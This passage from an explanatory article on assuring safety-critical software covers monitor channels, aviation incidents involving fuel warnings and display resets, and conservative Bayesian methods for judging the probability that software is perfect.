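F_A is the failure rate of the operational channel, P_B is the monitor's pnp, and M is the rate of failures that come from parts they share, such as sensors. If the channel fails once in a million hours and the monitor's pnp is 1 in 1,000, F_A × P_B is one undetected failure in a billion hours, the usual target for critical systems on airliners. M must be at least as small for the total to come close to that target. Littlewood and Rushby believe good design can make M that small, because it covers particular shared parts and not every possible misunderstanding of the requirements. They expect the monitor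 to avoid such misunderstandings because it checks rules from the safety case instead of the software's own requirements.

A monitor also introduces the danger of false alarms. It might catch every real failure and still raise alarms when nothing is wrong, so it needs a separate pnp for each kind of error. The rate of false alarms is at most the rate due to shared parts plus the product of the monitor's pnp for false alarms and the rate at which it would raise them if it were imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a pnp of around 1 in a million may be necessary where a false alarm is dangerous. If testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would seldom raise one, 1 in 1,000 may be enough.

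Designers then have to weigh the two risks, multiplying the rate of each kind of failure by the harm it causes. A false alarm that sends pilots to a checklist does little harm, but one that automatically switches off equipment may do a great deal.

### Monitoring the wrong property

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one of its four engines about 11 hours after take-off, according to *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). A few minutes later, a second engine began to fail. It recovered after the pilots opened valves that let the engines share fuel. Other tanks held fuel, but it had not been reaching the tanks that fed those two engines. The aircraft landed safely at Amsterdam on three engines.

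Two computers controlled the fuel, and the one in charge had lost the outputs it needed to move fuel between tanks. It stayed in control, possibly because the other computer was in worse condition. A separate device monitored fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning. The aircraft's warning computer was programmed to accept that warning only if both fuel computers had failed. It registered at least one as still working, so it disregarded the warning.

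Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to prevent false alarms, since the fuel computers had more sensor data and could judge the levels better. But the condition made the backup warning depend on the computers whose failure it was supposed to reveal. After the incident, the US Federal Aviation Administration received a recommendation to check that low-fuel warnings on airliners are independent of the systems that control and measure fuel, according to the *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* from the CAA, the British aviation regulator.

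Independence would have let the warning through, but Littlewood and Rushby think the monitor was also measuring the wrong thing. A low level in an engine's tank is a late sign of trouble, so they would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. This could have revealed the problem much earlier and was unlikely to cause false alarms.

American Airlines Flight 903 had the opposite problem, an alarm when the equipment was working. On 12 May 1997, the Airbus A300 stalled near West Palm Beach, Florida, rolled steeply from side to side and lost more than 3,000 feet. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US accident investigators, explains that the computers driving the cockpit displays treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of unreliable data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the computers reset themselves. The captain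 reported that the main displays disappeared for two to three seconds, leaving only the standby instruments.

The reset did not cause the accident. The NTSB attributed it to the crew, who let the airspeed fall too low and then did not recover properly from the stall. But the first officer said that the displays went blank "when the situation was at its gravest", and the investigators wanted Airbus to change the software to prevent this from happening again during a loss of control.

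The monitor on Flight 903 did what its designers had specified, so in Littlewood and Rushby's terms it did not fail. A more thorough proof of its code would have made no difference, because the mistake was in the specification, which treated a fast roll as evidence of bad data when it could equally well mean that the aircraft was in trouble. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor from the same information, and suggest changes such as adding checksums, which are extra digits that reveal corrupted data whatever the aircraft is doing.

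A monitored property may match the event behind it on one occasion and not on another, so the match is a matter of reliability rather than perfection. Suppose the property reveals nine out of ten failures of the operational channel. A perfect monitor of that property still misses one in ten, so it reduces the rate of undetected failures only tenfold. Lowering the monitor's pnp from 1 in 1,000 to zero would hardly change that.

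In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue for surrounding machine-learned components with guards, conventional software that blocks unsafe behaviour and may be simple enough to be possibly perfect. A guard needs its own information about the world, accurate enough for its check and independent of the component it guards. A guard that keeps a drone inside a geofence, the boundary of its permitted flying area, needs to know only the drone's position. But a guard that keeps a self-driving car from hitting people must first detect them, which usually takes machine learning too. In *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can assure the accuracy of a model of the world built with machine learning.

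## How likely is it that software is perfect?

The bound for a system with one possibly perfect channel depends on that channel's probability of non-perfection (pnp), and Littlewood and Rushby had no established way to find it. The pnp also matters for single-channel systems, because someone who is 95% confident that a program is perfect can be at least 95% confident that it will not fail, however long it is in service.

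Bertolino and Strigini (1998) formally introduced this kind of claim in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) developed a practical way to use it in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. They imagine a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure of no accident, an assessor would have to show that the system's pfd is no worse than about 1 in 100,000. A 90% probability of perfection also gives at least 90% confidence that there will be no accident, even over a million demands.

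### A worked case

Few regulators would accept a probability of perfection alone, because an imperfect program might fail constantly. Testing can limit that danger. Suppose an assessor starts 95% confident that a program is perfect and has no idea how bad it is otherwise. Write q for its pfd if it is imperfect. After n independent demands without failure, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it will survive another 10n:

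[0.95 + 0.05(1 − q)¹¹ⁿ] / [0.95 + 0.05(1 − q)ⁿ]

The denominator is the chance of passing the n test demands, and the numerator is the chance of passing those and the next 10n.

The assessor now looks for the value of q that makes the result as low as possible. If q is close to 1, an imperfect program would almost certainly have failed the tests, so a pass all but proves perfection. If q is tiny, the program will probably survive the next 10n demands anyway. The worst value lies in between. Write u for (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that an imperfect program passes the tests. The expression becomes (0.95 + 0.05u¹¹)/(0.95 + 0.05u), which is lowest when u is about 0.784 and q is about 0.24/n. That gives:

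(0.95 + 0.0034) / (0.95 + 0.0392) ≈ 0.964

With 1,000 test demands, the worst pfd is about 1 in 4,100. An imperfect program with this pfd has a 78% chance of passing the tests but only a 9% chance of handling the next 10,000 demands without failure. The result is at least 95% for any q and any length of service, because the numerator is at least 0.95 and the denominator is at most 1.

An assessor who starts from a uniform prior, which assigns zero probability to perfection, gets (n + 1)/(11n + 1) instead, or about 9% for large n.

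In this method, called conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states a few beliefs and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that spreading the 5% over many values of the pfd cannot give a lower result than putting it all at the single worst value.

They also warn that a prior can look pessimistic and still produce an optimistic prediction. If the assessor spreads the 5% evenly over every pfd from 0 to 1, an imperfect program would fail on half of all demands on average. But 1,000 demands without failure rule out nearly all such programs, and the chance of surviving the next 10,000 rises to 99.995%.

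The obvious objection to the 96.4% is that the assessor put in 95% at the start. The same calculation with other starting points shows how much depends on the prior:

| Prior probability of perfection | Worst-case chance of surviving another n demands | Another 10n demands | Any number of demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 90% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% | 95% |
| None, with a uniform prior (not a worst case) | 50% | 9% | 0% |

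Testing helps most when the prediction covers a period no longer than the test. Over a long service life, the prediction falls back towards the prior, which the assessor therefore has to justify.

### From modest claims to perfection

CBI grew out of the Sizewell B argument, in which the regulators had some confidence in a strong claim and then treated a weaker one as true. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines when that is legitimate. If an assessor has doubt x about the claim that the pfd is below y, the worst case is a pfd of exactly y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then x + y − xy. For example, an assessor needs 99.91% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000 to treat a pfd of 1 in 1,000 as certain.

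A little testing makes a large difference. If an assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 2,000, the worst-case chance of failure is about 1 in 95 before any tests and about 1 in 1,750 after only 50 demands without failure. Further testing cannot bring it below 1 in 2,000, because the worst case assigns the whole 99% to a pfd of exactly that figure. Allowing some chance that the software is perfect, however small, removes this limit.

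Bishop and colleagues concluded that enough successful demands could also bring confidence in perfection arbitrarily close to certainty. But they used the prior that is most conservative for predicting success on the next demand, not the one that is most conservative for judging perfection. They warned in the same paper that a prior that is conservative for one measure is generally not conservative for another.

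### What failure-free operation can add

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, worked out the worst case for perfection. The assessor must state a probability θ that the program is perfect and a doubt x that its pfd is above some value y. The rest of the belief, 1 − x − θ, lies somewhere between zero and y. In the worst case it sits so close to zero that no test could reveal it. After n demands without failure, the probability of perfection is at least:

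θ / [1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ]

With θ at 90%, x at 5% and y at 1 in 1,000, a thousand failure-free demands raise the probability of perfection to 92.9%, and 10,000 raise it to 94.7%. It stays there even after infinitely many demands, because testing cannot distinguish a perfect program from one whose pfd is extremely small.

An assessor could avoid the limit by ruling out small non-zero pfds. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the program is perfect and certain that, if it isn't, its pfd is at least 1 in 1,000. Then 10,000 demands raise confidence in perfection to 99.9995%. Zhao and colleagues do not think anyone could reasonably hold that belief. They suggest excluding priors that look unreasonable for most software, such as those that put a lump of probability on one exact non-zero pfd. As an illustration, they use a smooth, single-peaked beta distribution for the pfd of an imperfect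 program. The same 10,000 demands then raise confidence to 99.3%, and 100,000 raise it to 99.92%.

They accept that a regulator might reject the choice of curve, and a regulator would have good reason to. Under the most conservative curve they found for this example, an imperfect program has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a pfd below 1 in a million. Anyone who accepts the curve therefore accepts that nearly perfect programs are rare, which testing could not establish.

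### The record of earlier products

If tests of the program itself add so little, the prior has to come from elsewhere. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing it on the known effectiveness of verification or on the developer's record with similar products. For example, if a program contained two faults and verification had a 99% chance of catching each, the chance that none remained would be about 98%. Both sources rely on evidence from earlier programs, and nobody can know for certain that those programs were free of faults.

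Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, modelled how a developer's record can serve as evidence of perfection. They assume that a development process produces perfect programs with some unknown probability, which the assessor learns about from earlier products that have run without failure. In the simplest version, every imperfect program has the same known probability of failure on demand (pfd).

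The assessor must state more than one belief about the process to learn from the record of its earlier products. If the only belief is 5% doubt that the process produces perfect programs at least 90% of the time, the assessor learns nothing from the record, because in the worst case all the probability is at 90%. A second belief, such as 10% doubt that the process succeeds at least 99% of the time, makes learning possible. If imperfect programs have a pfd of 1 in 1,000, and ten earlier products have each handled 10,000 demands without failure, the first doubt falls from 5% to 2.1% and the second from 10% to 7.1%.

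With fifty products instead of ten, the doubts fall to 0.05% and 5.3%. Running the original ten for a million demands each makes almost no difference, because nearly every program with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 fails within the first 10,000. If imperfect programs fail only once in a million demands, ten products at 10,000 demands each barely reduce the doubts. Zhao and colleagues point out that few developers have many comparable products.

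They call the assumption of a single known pfd unrealistic, and their fuller model makes no assumption about how the pfds of imperfect programs vary. But to use that model, the assessor must also state a belief about how often the process produces an imperfect program that still passes its tests.

### Nearly perfect is sometimes enough

Another way past the limit is to stop trying to distinguish perfection from a very small pfd. In a paper on two-channel systems, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) call a channel quasi-perfect if its pfd is no higher than a threshold ε, chosen so that failures are unlikely to matter in practice. If a reactor protection system faces two demands a year for 50 years, or about 100 in total, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives 99% confidence that it will handle them all.

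The assessor still needs a prior belief in perfection itself, as well as a limit on the chance that the pfd exceeds some larger value y. Belief in quasi-perfection alone is not enough, because in the worst case the pfd could be just below or just above ε, and tests cannot tell these cases apart.

In one example, ε is 1 in a million, and the process produces perfect programs at least 90% of the time and programs with a pfd above about 1 in 730 at most 7.4% of the time. After 100,000 demands without failure, the chance that the channel is not quasi-perfect is at most 2.5%, and the chance that it is not perfect is at most 2.8%. After 10 million, the bound for not being quasi-perfect falls to about 1 in 760,000, but the bound for not being perfect is still 2.8%. The gain from claiming quasi-perfection instead of perfection appears once the number of tests exceeds 1/ε, which is 1 million here.

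The reactor's threshold of 1 in 10,000 requires far fewer tests. After 50,000 demands, an assessor with the same beliefs would have about 0.02% doubt that the channel is quasi-perfect. An assessor with a uniform prior would have 0.7% doubt, so the prior and the testing both contribute to confidence here.

That threshold would be too high for the two-channel bound. A quasi-perfect channel can fail, so Zhao and colleagues have to add a term of almost ε to the product of the two channels' figures:

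system pfd ≤ ε × (1 − p) + pfd_A × p

Here p is the chance that channel B is not quasi-perfect. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the bound cannot get much below 1 in 10,000, which is a thousand times the Sizewell B target of 1 in 10 million. For the bound to reach that target, ε would have to be about that small too, and the gain over pure perfection would appear only after more than 10 million tests.

### Where Assurance 2.0 gets its prior

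In Assurance 2.0, the safety case supplies the prior. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised August 2025) uses the example of an airliner. Regulations require that no failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type, which may exceed a billion hours. Testing alone cannot show that, but assessors also have the safety case. If it makes them 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, n hours of testing without failure support a prediction for the next 10n hours.

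Even so, a prediction for a billion hours would need 100 million hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that 10,000 hours might be adequate, because on the first day a regulator needs confidence only in the first few months of a few aircraft, not in the whole life of the fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next period, when more aircraft are flying.

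In the worked case, 10,000 test hours support a prediction for the next 100,000 hours, and the resulting 110,000 hours support one for the next 1.1 million. Five such steps bring the total past a billion hours. At each step, the worst-case chance of a failure in the coming period is 3.6%. The chance of any failure over the whole life stays at or below 5%, rather than the 18% obtained by adding the five figures, because one program cannot have the worst possible failure rate for every step. Early deployment lets the regulator reconsider while the fleet is small, but it does not improve the lifetime figure, and most of the evidence comes from flights carrying passengers.

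In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini call this the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in industries such as aviation. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million. DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for Level D, the least demanding level the paper lists. In their account, the extra work gives more confidence that the software has no faults.

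No one knows how confident to be that software is perfect when it has met its certification objectives. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers to consider 100 systems that had met a group of objectives and estimate how many might ever fail because of the faults those objectives target. They also proposed counting how many such systems had never failed in use. Their paper outlines these studies but has no results.

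Assurance 2.0 asks assessors to judge how much each piece of evidence changes their belief in a claim. They first establish what someone measured, for example that a team reviewed the requirements, and then what follows from it, for example that the requirements describe the right behaviour. One measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A review that would have approved the requirements even if they were wrong scores close to zero, however confident the reviewers are.

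This is a sensible way to choose evidence, but it does not produce the 95%. The confidence figures for a whole argument do not produce it either. Bloomfield and Rushby use those figures mainly for comparison, whereas the airliner prediction needs an absolute figure because the prior sets its lower bound. Where a case needs a probability, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating it in the claim and supporting it with evidence inside the argument. For perfection, that evidence would again have to come from records of earlier products and of verification, which Strigini and Povyakalo say are not widely available.

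Formal proof looks like the best route to a high prior probability of perfection, but it shows only that software meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who wrote that whether a specification does something useful "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument". AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce, but it has not removed doubt about the specification.

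### How much must an assessor state?

A reviewer of the 2017 paper on quasi-perfection asked why assessors who will not state their full beliefs should be more willing to state parts of them, when the legal consequences of a mistake are the same. Zhao and colleagues replied that a few figures are much easier to give than a complete probability distribution. If an assessor cannot justify even those figures, the honest course is to refuse to make the claim.

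In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) generalise CBI so that an assessor can divide the possible pfds into any number of ranges and state a probability for each. The method then finds the lowest probability of surviving the next m demands that is consistent with those beliefs and the test record, including any failures. As the ranges become narrower, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference with a complete prior.

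Salako and Muhammad also show that an assessor who leaves some beliefs unstated needs more testing to support the same claim. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure give about a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46. When they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of the probability of failure on demand, they needed 46,861 failure-free demands to support the same claim, about ten times as many.

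The generalisation also deals with a weakness in the worked case. A single failure shows that the program is imperfect, and at worst an imperfect program fails almost every time, so the guaranteed chance of surviving further demands drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this drop as realistic, since operators usually withdraw a supposedly faultless system when it fails. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor can still make a useful prediction after a failure, but only with good evidence beforehand that the pfd would be low even if the program were imperfect. They acknowledge that for the most demanding targets, the assessor's stated beliefs will strongly influence the result.

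### When tests do not resemble service

All these calculations assume that demands are independent. In practice, one demand may closely resemble the last, in which case a second success adds little evidence. Salako and Muhammad report that Salako and Xingyu Zhao applied CBI to a model that allows such correlation and found that small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that test demands come in batches of ten, so alike that a program passes or fails each batch as a whole. The Sizewell B test of about 4,600 demands would provide only as much evidence as 460 independent ones, and the doubt that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 would be 63% instead of 1%. In the worked case, if service demands are still independent, the worst-case chance of surviving another 10n demands falls only from 96.4% to 95.3%. The 95% floor stays the same because a perfect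 program handles every demand correctly, whatever order they come in.

The floor also holds under some changes in operating conditions. A pfd depends on how often each kind of demand occurs, so a figure from one plant may be wrong for another. According to Strigini and Povyakalo, a probability of perfection carries over to any new use in which the range of possible demands and the correct responses are the same. If an aircraft meets a kind of demand that its designers never considered, neither the prior nor the test record covers it. They also don't cover changed software, so the assessor has to justify a new prior after any change, including a repair.
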